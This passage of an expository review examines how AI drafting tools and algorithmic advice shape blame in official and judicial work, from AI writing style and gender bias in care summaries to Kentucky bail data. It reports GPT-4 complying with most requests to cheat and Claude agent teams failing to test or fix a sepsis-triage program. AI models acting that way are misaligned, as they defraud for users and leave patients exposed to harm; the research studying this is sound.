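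All these readers were students or members of the public. Judges regularly decide who did what, so they may be harder to influence. Neither set of experiments included a machine that advised the official, and such advice could affect blame in other ways.

### The grammar of AI text

GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, uses about half as many agentless passives (passive verbs with no stated actor) as people do. If AI tools instead used more of them than people do, official documents would probably name fewer actors as agencies adopted the tools.

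Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, measured this with thousands of English texts, including academic papers, news, fiction and television scripts. They gave six models roughly the first 500 words of each text, asked for 500 more in the same style, and compared the result with what the human author had written next. The versions of Llama 3 that Meta had not yet trained to follow instructions stayed closer to the human rates for most features, so the difference seems to come from that training.

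Other evidence supports this. *Analyzing Students' Statistics Writing* (2026) found more agentless passives in expert statistical writing than in AI text or in student reports written before language models. In *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters*, the linguist Karolina Rudnicka told the Reuters Institute that ChatGPT and the writing tool Grammarly avoid the passive when they review drafts.

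Reinhart and colleagues found that GPT-4o used nominalisations 2.1 times as often as human writers. Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026), in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, found the same tendency in seven newer open models across conversation, academic writing, instructions, fiction and news, except in fiction by the Qwen models. Their prompts described the writing task, whereas Reinhart and colleagues supplied the start of a human text, so the tendency doesn't depend on that earlier test's setup.

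Models also change what kind of subject a verb takes. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) found that all nine recent models they examined, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6, were more likely than human writers to give a lifeless subject a verb that normally needs a living one, as in "this asymmetry bites". The habit may be weakening in some models, since Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor on nearly all the features the study associates with difficult reading. The study did not count passives that leave out who acted.

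An official document written the same way might contain the sentence "the assessment recommends detention". The sentence is active and has a clear subject, but a court cannot put questions to an assessment.

Pronouns may also disappear. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports half as many pronouns in essays that people wrote with language models as in essays they wrote alone. Even when the researchers asked models for minimal edits, pronouns fell by 31 to 56 per cent. In a police report, "I" is the most important pronoun to keep because it identifies the writer as the person who acted.

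Suppose an officer types "I stopped the car because I smelled alcohol" and a tool changes it to "The odour of alcohol prompted a traffic stop". The new sentence no longer mentions the officer, turns the stop into a noun, and presents the smell as the cause. A study that counted passives would miss this change because the new sentence is in the active voice.

This example is invented, and the counts don't show how often this happens. Most nominalisations, such as "development", don't hide a particular person, and a missing pronoun may have referred to an object rather than a person. None of these studies used police reports or court orders, and a supplier could instruct its model to write in the first person.

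### Summaries of social-care notes

Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, came closer to official work by using real records from a London local authority. Social workers there write a short description of each older person's needs, which helps the authority decide what care to provide. AI summaries are attractive because a full care record can cover decades. The Home Office has tried them on asylum cases for similar reasons.

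Rickman tested whether models describe the same needs as less serious when the person is a woman. Starting with notes on 617 people, Rickman made a second version of each that changed only the gender, so that "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith". The study excluded notes that would not make sense after the swap, such as those mentioning a mastectomy. Four models then summarised both versions at six length settings, producing 29,616 summaries.

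Llama 3 showed no significant difference in how it described men and women, but Google's Gemma did. Gemma used "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women, and 18 of its 19 uses of "disabled" were about men. It more often described men as having a "complex" medical history, and more often wrote that women were managing "despite" their problems. In one pair, it described the man as having "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19" and the woman as having "subsequent health complications".

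Gemma rarely invented illnesses. Rickman checked for 54 medical terms and found only 18 invented ones in about 1.6 million opportunities across all the models. The differences came mainly from omissions, which a busy reader would find harder to notice than a false diagnosis.

So a language model can soften official accounts of people's needs, and can soften some people's more than others'. But Llama 3's result doesn't show that the model avoids euphemism, because a model that softened everyone's needs equally would also pass this test. Rickman also didn't measure whether care managers gave women less help after reading the summaries. Both newer models were small ones from 2024.

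Rickman studied how models describe needs and did not count sentences that left out who acted, but one pair of summaries shows how wording can hide a decision. Gemma wrote that the man "is unable to receive chemotherapy" and that chemotherapy "is not recommended" for the woman. Rickman rightly presents the man's version as the more direct description of disability. But the woman's version at least implies that somebody made a recommendation, and a relative could ask who. The man's version presents what may have been a doctor's decision as a fact about the patient.

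### The missing measurement

No published study seems to count how often real official documents lose a named actor when officials write them with AI. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (2026) discusses a news summary that says "He then died in an officer-involved shooting", but only as an example of what researchers should look for. *Frame In, Frame Out* (2025) compared 27 summarising models and found that several framed the news more than human writers did. However, framing covers many kinds of emphasis, and a summary can frame a story heavily while naming everyone in it.

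The claim that AI softens official accounts of harm is therefore an inference from evidence that AI text tends to rely on nouns and inanimate subjects, and that ordinary readers blame a person less when a sentence doesn't mention that person. The inference is reasonable, but AI text also uses the passive less, which counts against it, and officials may put the missing names back when they edit. Agencies also wrote "officer-involved shooting" long before they had language models, so the human reports that AI replaces may be no better.

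A direct test would not be very difficult. Researchers could take a set of body-camera recordings and collect three texts for each: a report the officer wrote unaided, the AI's first draft, and the version the officer signed. For every arrest, search or use of force, they would record whether each text names who did it.

They would also have to check that the name is right. The sentence that harmed Dolan was "Dolan pulled a knife", but his friend had pulled it, as only the recording shows. The sentence names an actor and uses an active verb, so it would score perfectly on a count of grammar alone.

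## Experiments on blame and felt responsibility

Participants in the wording experiments judged someone who had acted without a machine's advice. Advice from software could affect responsibility in two ways. Observers might blame an official less for a harmful decision if a machine recommended it, and people might behave worse, or feel less responsible, when a machine stands between them and the act. One effect can occur without the other. For example, the public might blame an official just as much as before, while the official behaves as if the machine offered protection.

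### A judge who followed the algorithm

Some legal scholars worry that a judge whose decision turns out badly can deflect blame by pointing to a risk score, but only if the judge followed it. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The paradox of algorithms and blame on public decision-makers*, tested this with a story in which a judge grants probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then gets drunk again, crashes and kills a pedestrian. In one version the judge decides alone. In the others the judge first gets advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both, and either follows a recommendation of probation or rejects a recommendation of jail.

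Two samples of Americans, of 923 and 1,842 people, rated how much they blamed the judge on a scale from 1 to 10. They blamed a judge who followed the algorithm more than one who decided alone, by about 9 per cent of the scale, or a little under one point. Rejecting the algorithm's advice raised blame by about 6 per cent, which was not significantly different. Participants also blamed the algorithm, but this did not reduce their blame of the judge. It made little difference whether the advice came from an algorithm or a probation officer.

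These increases were small, and neither was statistically significant when Ozer and colleagues repeated the experiment with another 1,423 people. The second study suggests a possible reason why the algorithm did not protect the judge from blame. When the judge agreed with the algorithm, participants were more likely to think that the judge should have relied more on personal judgement, and those who thought so blamed the judge more.

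In Ray Dolan's case, the judge made the opposite mistake and jailed someone on false information. Ozer and colleagues could not test wrongful detention with their story, since nobody can know whether a jailed driver would have crashed, but in Dolan's case a recording proves the error. People might forgive a judge who trusted a false police report more readily than one who trusted a bad forecast, or they might be angrier because somebody could have checked it.

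### When advice does lower blame

*The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It?* (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, 2022) summarises experiments using scenarios from courts, hiring, admissions and healthcare, each with an outcome that suggested racial bias. Participants held the biased decision-maker less responsible when an AI system had contributed, even though they expected algorithms to be less accurate in these areas. A human adviser lowered responsibility by about as much. The summary does not give the size of the effect, so it is hard to compare with the small increases that Ozer and colleagues found.

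The kind of harm may explain the difference. An accusation of bias is partly about motive, and following advice from a system that many people consider neutral suggests an innocent reason for the decision. A judge who releases a dangerous driver can be accused of poor judgement, and deferring to software can look like more of the same. Neither study compared the two kinds of harm, so this is a guess.

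Both earlier studies asked people for their opinions. Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, instead let people punish someone at their own expense. First, 60 participants chose between keeping 100 points, worth £4, and keeping 60 while a charity received 40. Some had read advice to be selfish or to share, written by a person or by GPT-4. Then 633 Americans learned what each participant had chosen and what kind of advice, if any, the participant had received. These evaluators could spend up to 20 of their own points on punishment, and each point spent took three from the participant.

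Evaluators spent an average of 5.41 points punishing people who had been selfish without any advice, 4.34 punishing those who had followed selfish advice, and 6.12 punishing those who had ignored advice to share. The source of the advice made no difference to punishment, which after selfish advice averaged 4.33 points when an AI had written it and 4.35 when a human had. Yet evaluators considered selfish people more responsible when the advice they followed came from AI, so a higher rating of responsibility does not always bring a heavier penalty.

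All three studies compared AI with a human adviser, and none found that AI protected the decision-maker from blame better. They disagree about whether any advice does. Part of the reason may be that Leib and colleagues studied private individuals, whom bad advice partly excused, whereas a judge's job includes deciding independently. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the MIT scenarios included courts.

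Results for public administration are also mixed. *The effects of artificial intelligence and victims' deservingness* (Tao, Wan and Wen, 2025) reports a survey experiment in which 1,098 Chinese citizens assigned less blame for errors when AI had made the decision or assisted with it. *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* reports a Dutch experiment in which 2,483 people held public organisations just as responsible for discrimination by an algorithm as for discrimination by staff. But they assigned more responsibility when the organisation had developed the algorithm itself than when an outside company had. An agency might therefore attract less blame for buying a discriminatory tool than for building the same one, although it chose to use the tool in both cases.

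### Sharing responsibility with a machine

In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) asked 1,801 people across four studies to divide responsibility between two members of a team. Each study describes a team at a bank that makes a mistake while processing loan applications, such as discriminating against some applicants. An audit finds the team responsible but does not identify which member made the mistake. One member is always human, and the other is an AI system in one version of the story and a human in the other.

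Participants used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate how much responsibility the first team member had. Some imagined being that person, while others judged an employee. The first member received 7 to 14 more points when the partner was an AI than when the partner was a human colleague. In the fourth study, participants who imagined themselves in the team assigned themselves 55.6 points when paired with an AI and 45.3 when paired with a colleague. This is surprising because people usually try to shift blame away from themselves, and software might seem a convenient target.

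Nyilasy and colleagues think the reason is autonomy. In the second study, participants saw the human as freer to act independently when their partner was an AI, and this perception accounted for a little under half of the effect. The results did not depend on whether AI threatened participants' sense of their own worth, or on how much of a mind they thought it had.

*Me and the Other. Why we can't blame the algorithm?*, from Poznań University of Economics and Business, reports similar results from experiments with more than 400 managers. In a dilemma about whether to use sensitive personal information when recruiting staff, managers took more responsibility for a possible ethical breach when an algorithm had recommended it than when the human resources department had. In ethically neutral situations, the source of the recommendation made no difference.

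A larger share of responsibility is not necessarily a larger amount, though. In the second study by Nyilasy and colleagues, observers gave the human about 65 points out of 100 when the partner was an AI, which left about 35 for a partner that cannot be held accountable. None of the studies included a person working alone. An AI partner may leave people with more responsibility than a human partner would, but still less than they would have alone.

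Blaming the human may also be unfair. Participants held the human more responsible because the partner was a machine, even though nothing in the stories suggested that the human had made the mistake. An officer with little control over a drafting tool could become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for the system's failure.

### Asking a machine to cheat

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied what people do before any harm has occurred. Participants saw the results of ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by reporting higher numbers than they saw. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others had a machine report for them and gave it instructions in one of three ways.

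| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| They reported the numbers themselves | About 95% |
| They told the machine which number to report for each roll | About 75% |
| They chose honest or dishonest example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| They set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

To cheat by writing rules, a participant had to state the lie, for example by telling the machine to report a six after rolling a two. A participant who turned a dial towards profit could produce the same kind of lie without stating it. The first study, with 597 people, assigned participants to one of these methods. In the second, with 801 people, those in the machine groups could choose whether to delegate, and about half did. Honesty rates among these delegators were very similar.

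Vague instructions seem to matter more than the use of a machine. When Köbis and colleagues let people write instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter of the instructions asked for cheating, with no clear difference between those for humans and those for machines. The gap was also small in a game about declaring income for tax, where people wanted a machine to declare 82.9 per cent of their income and a human to declare 85.0 per cent. But only machines worked from the dial, so humans were not tested in the same way. A manager who tells an employee to "hit the target" might feel just as little responsibility for the lie that follows.

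The larger difference was in how often agents followed the instructions. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, GPT-4 complied with 93 per cent of requests for full cheating in the die-roll game, compared with 42 per cent for human agents. In the tax game the figures were 61 and 26 per cent. The human agents often refused even though it lost them money. An agency that replaces clerks with software may therefore lose people who would have refused an improper instruction. However, all the models tested date from 2024 or earlier, and they complied with requests to cheat less often when explicitly told not to cheat.

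Köbis and colleagues also measured participants' moral emotions, but found no clear pattern. Their results therefore show that people acted less honestly, but not that they felt less responsible. They point out that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person. An agency can log a dial setting or a written prompt, whereas a supervisor's spoken hint leaves no record.

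### Handing over a difficult choice

In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) measured felt responsibility more directly, using a choice from which participants gained no money. Participants could have $5 spent on a mosquito net for one child or $7 on vitamin A for seven children. Before choosing, half could hand the decision to another participant and half could hand it to an AI. The researchers made the donation for one participant in ten.

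Among 800 participants, mostly students, 17 per cent of those who could delegate to an AI did so, compared with 6.75 per cent of those who could delegate to a person. Larger samples from Germany and the United States gave 27.8 and 18.3 per cent. On a five-point scale, people who delegated rated their responsibility about 0.76 points lower than those who decided for themselves, and the difference was 0.24 points larger when the delegate was an AI. Delegating may have reduced their sense of responsibility, but people who already felt less responsible may also have been more willing to delegate.

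In the student sample, 44 per cent of those who delegated to an AI wrote that it would make a better decision, and 19 per cent mentioned handing over responsibility. Among those who delegated to a person, the figures were about 4 and 44 per cent. Hüholt and Szech suspect that people partly talk themselves into trusting AI. Participants rated its ability to make moral decisions slightly higher when they could delegate a real donation to it than when the donation was imaginary (2.81 compared with 2.63 out of 5). An official who wants to avoid a hard choice may likewise come to believe sincerely that the software is better at making it.

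### Diffusion in teams of AI agents

Teams made up entirely of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with some independence, can also fail to prevent harm. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, use "diffusion of responsibility" for cases where agents in a team fail to prevent a harm that they would prevent when working alone. This definition describes behaviour, so it doesn't require the agents to feel anything. It also differs from Naumov and Tao's definition, which concerns who could have prevented the outcome.

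In the main experiment, Anthropic's Claude models wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to decide how far to put patients before savings. In some runs one agent did all the work, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents.

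With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the experiment, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs written by teams than for programs written by a single agent. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 1 and 5 points for the two less capable models.

To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had another Claude model read the agents' transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, noticed that patients would come to harm, and tried to fix the problem. Teams of Mythos Preview agents did all three less often than a single agent. Across the models, these behaviours statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the gap. The model labelling the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, which could have biased its labels, although it had to support each one with a quotation.

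Naming one coding agent as safety lead, with permission to change any file, worked well for three of the five models. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager. Telling every agent it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably fix the problem, and neither did having agents review each other's work.

Diffusion was a weaker explanation in a second task, in which agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation. Teams and single agents differed by 3 to 17 points, and the three behaviours consistently explained part of that gap for only one model. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, so teams built on other companies' models may behave differently.

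Dolan's county could have a similar problem if it linked tools for transcription, drafting and summarising. Each tool could do its own part correctly without any of them checking the sentence about the knife against the recording. A safety lead might catch the error, but the county would still need a human overseer of the kind Thompson proposed to answer for the whole chain.

### Why the results clash

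People who imagined working with an AI took more responsibility, yet people who actually handed a decision to one reported feeling less. The timing of their judgements explains much of this conflict. Nyilasy and colleagues told participants about a mistake that had already happened and from which they had gained nothing. Someone looking back wants to know who should answer for the harm, and software is a poor candidate. Participants in the die-roll and donation experiments were looking ahead to a choice, and they could use the machine to get money or avoid a burden. The same officer could therefore rely too much on a drafting tool one evening and accept the blame for its error a month later.

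Participants who accept responsibility in an imaginary bank also face no real consequences. Hüholt and Szech tested how much such consequences matter by making the donation imaginary for some participants and real for others. Delegation to AI was 25.9 per cent with an imaginary donation and 29.7 per cent with a real one, while delegation to a person was 20.7 and 15.9 per cent. The preference for AI over a human delegate was thus about 5 percentage points when the donation was imaginary and about 14 when it was real. Surveys about imaginary choices may therefore underestimate how attractive it is to leave a decision to a machine. However, with real money at stake in the punishment experiment, evaluators treated people alike whether they had followed AI or human advice.

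People also judge themselves more gently than they judge others. In the fourth study by Nyilasy and colleagues, participants assigned 64 points of responsibility to an employee working with an AI, but only 56 to themselves in the same position. The difference was about as large when the partner was human, so this leniency isn't specific to working with AI.

Someone who sets a vague goal has more room for excuses than the judge in the drunk-driving story, who receives a clear recommendation and makes a clear choice. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), one party tells another to make money, and the second decides to do it by hacking into banks. Participants put more blame on whichever party did the hacking, whether it was a person or an AI. A manager who gives software a vague target may therefore be more tempted to let it cheat and less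 likely to get the blame. If a benefits agency tells a system to "reduce overpayments" and it wrongly stops people's payments, observers may focus on what the system did and overlook who chose the target.

### From lay participants to officials

Most participants in these experiments were members of the public or students. Their opinions matter because the public supplies jurors and, in many American states, elects judges. But blame in a survey may have no consequences. Ozer and colleagues found no effect on whether participants would vote for the judge. Appeal courts, disciplinary boards and other forums that usually hold officials to account also differ from surveys because they apply rules, hear arguments and have to give reasons.

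Lay participants are an even weaker guide to how officials behave. Someone in the die-roll game could earn at most 60 cents, and nobody would ask about a particular roll. A judge has taken an oath, may decide thousands of cases and might have a mistake reported in the newspaper. The oath and publicity could make judges more careful than the participants, but a heavy workload could make them less careful. Finding out whether judges follow recommendations requires court data, such as bail records from Kentucky. The managers in the Polish experiments were closer to officials, but they were deciding how to recruit staff and had no legal power over anyone's liberty.

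Officials may also have less choice than the participants. Many people in the delegation experiments could decide whether to use a machine, while a police officer may have to use whatever tool the department has bought. Nyilasy and colleagues suggest the effect they found might reverse if people knew the human had to follow a set procedure. Observers might then blame Dolan's officer less and the department more, which would be fairer if the officer had no time to check the draft.

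None of these experiments tested an official who signs a document that AI has drafted. Signing a draft differs from following advice because the signer presents the words as their own. The experimenters also told participants that a machine was involved, and usually what it had recommended or done. People who read Dolan's police report may not know that software wrote the first draft. If they don't, they will probably judge the officer as the author of the sentence about the knife.

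## Court data on judges who are given risk scores and recommendations

The most useful court records on how judges respond to risk scores come from Kentucky. Judges there had been getting risk scores for decades before the state began adding recommendations in June 2011. The formula for the scores stayed the same, so researchers can separate the effect of the recommendations from the effect of the scores.

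### How a points-based score works

After an arrest in Kentucky, a pretrial officer interviewed the defendant, filled in a checklist and phoned a judge, who decided on bail within a few minutes. The judge could require money for release or choose "lenient bail", which required none.

McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, reproduces the checklist that the state used from March 2011 to mid-2013. It had 12 yes-or-no questions, and answers that suggested the defendant might miss court or be arrested again added points, up to a total of 24. A score of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. These two invented defendants give the same answers to every question except one:

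| Answer | Defendant A | Defendant B |
|---|---|---|
| New charge while another case is pending | 7 | 7 |
| Earlier failure to appear in court | 2 | 2 |
| Earlier misdemeanour convictions | 2 | 2 |
| History of drug or alcohol abuse | 2 | 2 |
| No verified means of support | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **13** | **14** |
| Risk level the judge hears | Moderate | High |
| Recommendation from June 2011 | No money bail | None |

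Defendant B loses the recommendation because B lacks proof of income. A false police report could have the same effect if it led to a charge in one of the three highest felony classes, which also added a point. The judge would not know how close B was to the cutoff, because officers passed on the risk level but not the points. They reported a defendant with 6 points the same way as one with 13.

Statistics can rank defendants by risk, but somebody has to decide how much risk is too much. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and risk tools, calls the choice of threshold normative, not empirical. Kentucky's legislature set a generous threshold, recommending lenient bail for scores below 14. About 90 per cent of cases scored below 14, although judges had been granting lenient bail in only 32 per cent. To match judges' existing practice, the legislature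 would have had to set the threshold at 4. The recommendation for Defendant A therefore results from a choice by legislators who know nothing about the case.

### What happened when Kentucky added recommendations

In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2025), the economist Alex Albright treated the new law as a natural experiment and analysed about 131,000 first bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013. The law also directed police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences, so Albright left those offences out.

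The first research design, difference-in-differences, compares how two groups changed over time. Defendants with low or moderate scores began to get a recommendation, while those with high scores did not. Lenient bail rose by 15 percentage points more in the group with recommendations, an increase of about 50 per cent from a starting rate of 31 per cent. If judges had simply become more lenient in general, perhaps because the jails were full, both groups should have benefited.

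The second design, which economists call difference-in-discontinuities, focuses on defendants near the line between 13 and 14 points. Even before the law, those just below the line were 6.5 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail. Judges heard "moderate" instead of "high" for them, and fewer of them had felony convictions. After the law, the gap was 12.7 percentage points. Subtracting the old gap from the new one removes the influences that already existed before the law and leaves 6.2 percentage points attributable to the recommendation.

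One complication is that the law also required judges to consider the risk level, so some may have been hearing it for the first time. To find out how common this was, Albright looked at the cutoff between 5 and 6 points, where the risk level changes but the recommendation doesn't.

| Gap in lenient bail, in percentage points | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| Between 13 and 14 points (level and recommendation change) | 6.5 | 12.7 |
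| Between 5 and 6 points (only the level changes) | 7.9 | 9.9 |

If the risk level had its full effect only when judges heard it, they must have heard it in about 80 per cent of cases before the law (7.9 divided by 9.9). Allowing for the other 20 per cent reduces the effect of the recommendation to between 4.6 and 6.2 percentage points. Only 16 per cent of defendants who scored 14 points got lenient bail, so this is a 30 to 40 per cent rise in the rate of lenient bail for marginal cases.

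This adjustment assumes that judges had been using the levels equally often at both lines. A simpler check that doesn't need this assumption is to look at defendants who faced only a misdemeanour charge and had no risk points. The judge can have learned very little from hearing "low risk" in these cases, yet the share of these defendants given lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 per cent.

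The recommendations clearly changed decisions, but only about five or six of every hundred defendants just below the cutoff avoided money bail because of them. Court data can reveal this effect across thousands of cases, though nobody can identify the defendants whose outcomes it changed.

### Better information or less liability

Why would a judge act differently without learning anything new about the defendant? Albright compares two theories, using a model in which a judge cares only about damage to their reputation. The judge sets money bail if

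*q* × *D* < *p* × *B*

Here *p* is the chance that a defendant released without money bail will miss court or be arrested again, and *B* is the harm to the judge if that happens. *q* is the chance that money bail will keep the defendant in jail, and *D* is the harm to the judge from jailing them. *B* is usually large because everyone can see the mistake. When a defendant stays in jail, nobody can find out whether they would have come to court and avoided arrest.

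On the first theory, a recommendation only supplies information, so it can only change *p*. Most judges already knew the risk level, so lenient bail should not have become more common. On the second theory, the recommendation lowers *B*, because a judge who followed it can share the blame with the legislature. For example, if *p* is 0.2, *B* is 10, *q* is 0.5 and *D* is 3, then *pB* is 2 and *qD* is 1.5, so the judge sets bail. If the recommendation reduces *B* to 7, *pB* falls to 1.4 and the judge releases the defendant.

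Lenient bail rose, which counts against the first theory. The rise doesn't establish the second theory, because a larger *D* would also produce it. If judges took the new law as a sign that jailing people for lack of money had become less acceptable, *D* might increase from 3 to 5. A judge would then compare 2.5 with 2 and release the defendant, without expecting any protection from blame. Some judges may also have complied because the legislature had asked them to, or because they had to give a reason for departing from the recommendation, although a phrase such as "flight risk" was enough.

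Kentucky's records show what judges decided but not why, and Albright's direct evidence about liability is anecdotal. It includes judges in New York who said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In a March 2024 draft, Albright wrote that recommendations gave judges "reputational cover", while the 2025 version refers to reduced liability. In the abstract on the Minneapolis Federal Reserve's website, Albright mentions only a change in "the cost of certain decisions", which the data support.

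### What judges say about cover

Interviews give more direct evidence of judges' motives. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2024), Esthappan interviewed 27 judges in four large American criminal courts. Many feared releasing someone who then hurt another person, and judges in two of the counties had to stand for re-election. The judges described no similar public reaction to jailing a low-risk defendant.

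One judge, whom Esthappan calls Hall, admitted using the score as a justification when a victim wanted someone locked up and the judge did not. In hearings Esthappan observed, judges announced at the start that a "statistically validated risk assessment" guided their decisions. When they disagreed with a score, they introduced their ruling with "despite" and gave a brief reason. Another judge detained a defendant with a low score because the case involved a high-capacity gun magazine, which the score did not take into account.

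So at least some judges use scores to defend their decisions. But they may have already made those decisions for other reasons, and we can't tell from the interviews how often the score changed the outcome. Judge Brown's account gives more reason to worry that it did, because this judge turned straight to the page with the score when there was no time to read the file.

Following a recommendation may not protect judges from blame. In surveys by Ozer and colleagues, respondents did not blame a judge any less for following an algorithm. This is compatible with the Kentucky findings, because judges can act on a mistaken belief about public opinion. A statute also backed Kentucky's recommendation, while the judge in the surveys had only advice.

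### Trials in Utah and Wisconsin

In a randomised trial, researchers provide scores in cases chosen at random, so they don't have to rely on a change in the law. The largest recent trial tested the Public Safety Assessment, which calculates risk from age and eight facts about criminal history and turns it into a recommendation. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) covers 9,855 first arrests in four Utah counties. No lawyer or defendant appeared before the judge at this stage. Judges read the charges, a paragraph or two of sworn statement from the police and any criminal record they chose to look up. In a randomly chosen half of cases, they also saw the assessment.

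Judges were much harsher than the tool recommended. They required cash bail against its recommendation in 52.7 per cent of all cases when they couldn't see the recommendation and 46.1 per cent when they could. The counts that Imai and colleagues give imply that, among people the tool recommended releasing, judges released about 20 per cent without seeing the recommendation and about 28 per cent after seeing it.

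This relative increase is similar to the one in Kentucky, although the Utah judges received the score and the recommendation together. The Utah judges released about 15 per cent of the people the tool did not recommend releasing, whether or not they saw the tool. Some legal scholars expect judges to be afraid of releasing anyone against a tool's advice, but that fear should have made the release rate for this group lower when judges saw the tool.

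An earlier trial of the same tool in Dane County, Wisconsin, also found a shift towards harsher decisions. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) report in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* that court commissioners released 45 per cent of defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of new crime without payment when they had the tool, and 58 per cent when they did not. The tool made no measurable difference to new arrests, missed court dates or days in jail. Griffin and colleagues suspect that it was poor at distinguishing risky defendants from safe ones, and that bail itself deterred very few people.

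In Utah, an error in the police statement would matter more than anything in the score. If the officer in Ray Dolan's case had wrongly sworn that Dolan pulled a knife, the judge would have read that claim with nobody there to object. The assessment would not have corrected it, because it doesn't check what happened at the scene.

### Judges who ignore the tools

The effects of a new tool may also fade or not extend to incarceration rates. The Intercept (2020) reports that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months after Kentucky made risk assessments compulsory. But a brief for the American Constitution Society (2018) concludes that reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration rates. It also reports that judges varied widely in how closely they followed the recommendations.

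Virginia uses its tool when sentencing people for felonies, partly to identify those whom judges could safely keep out of prison. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that high scores led to longer sentences and low scores to shorter ones, but found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Stevenson and Doleac also found that the recommendations' influence declined over time. Judges tended to be more lenient than the tool advised towards some groups, notably young defendants. Youth raises the risk of reoffending, but judges have long treated it as a reason for mercy. Judges were also harsher than advised towards Black defendants. In using their discretion, judges thus applied both a widely accepted principle and what looks like bias, and a defendant could not tell from a score in the file which of them had affected the sentence.

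Judges in Pennsylvania hardly used a sentencing tool that the state had spent almost a decade developing. Pruss (2023) interviewed 23 judges and other court officials about it for *Ghosting the Machine*. After activists and lawyers objected, the state had removed the risk score from what judges saw. The tool only encouraged judges to order a further report on defendants rated low or high risk. Judges called it "useless" and "a non-thing", and some did not know that their courts were supposed to be using it.

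Pruss thinks judges generally ignored the risk tool mainly because of how the state designed and introduced it, not because they distrusted technology. Most of the judges wanted more data. By adopting the tool, the state met its legal duty and appeared to have done something about mass incarceration. Blaming the algorithm for a harsh sentence in such a case would be wrong, because the judge probably never looked at it.

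*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, compares judges' bail decisions with an algorithm's predictions. It finds that 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most did no better than chance. An override does at least make it clear that the judge, not the tool, chose the outcome.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have had at most modest effects on judges and that there is little sign of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. The large percentages from Kentucky are more consistent with this than they appear, because a 40 per cent rise from a low starting point amounts to only about six more people in a hundred. Nearly all the evidence comes from the United States and from simple tools that give judges a number or a category. Judges may find it harder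 to disregard a draft order that already includes written reasons.

### The same score for rich and poor defendants

An average effect close to zero can hide large effects in opposite directions. In *Impact of Risk Assessment on Judges' Fairness in Sentencing Relatively Poor Defendants* (2019), Skeem, Scurich and Monahan gave 340 judges a made-up case to sentence. The defendant was either relatively poor or relatively affluent, and only some judges received risk information. That information made judges less likely to imprison the affluent defendant and more likely to imprison the poor one, even after controlling for the judges' sex, race, politics and jurisdiction.

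The information was the same for both defendants, so the difference must come from how judges used it. Judges may have seen a poor person's risk as a danger and an affluent person's as a problem that treatment or family could manage, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation. In a real court, either judge could truthfully say they had considered the risk assessment, and nobody looking at only one defendant's sentence would notice the unequal treatment.

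The experiment also does not show whether the score changed the judges' estimate of the risk or how much they cared about it. To separate these effects, Green and Chen asked 2,140 lay people to make hypothetical decisions about pretrial release or government home-improvement loans (*Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, 2021). They compared decisions made with and without an algorithm's help at the same level of perceived risk.

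The algorithm made participants' predictions more accurate, but it also changed how they weighed risk against other aims. In the bail cases they reacted more strongly to increases in perceived risk, which raised the racial disparity in detention by 1.9 per cent. In the loan cases they became more cautious at every level of risk and gave 8.3 per cent less aid. The participants were not judges, so the effects on judges may be larger or smaller. Still, a score can evidently change how people weigh risk even without a recommendation. An agency that says it only provides predictions may therefore be changing the policy that officials apply, without anyone having decided to.

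### What Loomis could and could not trace

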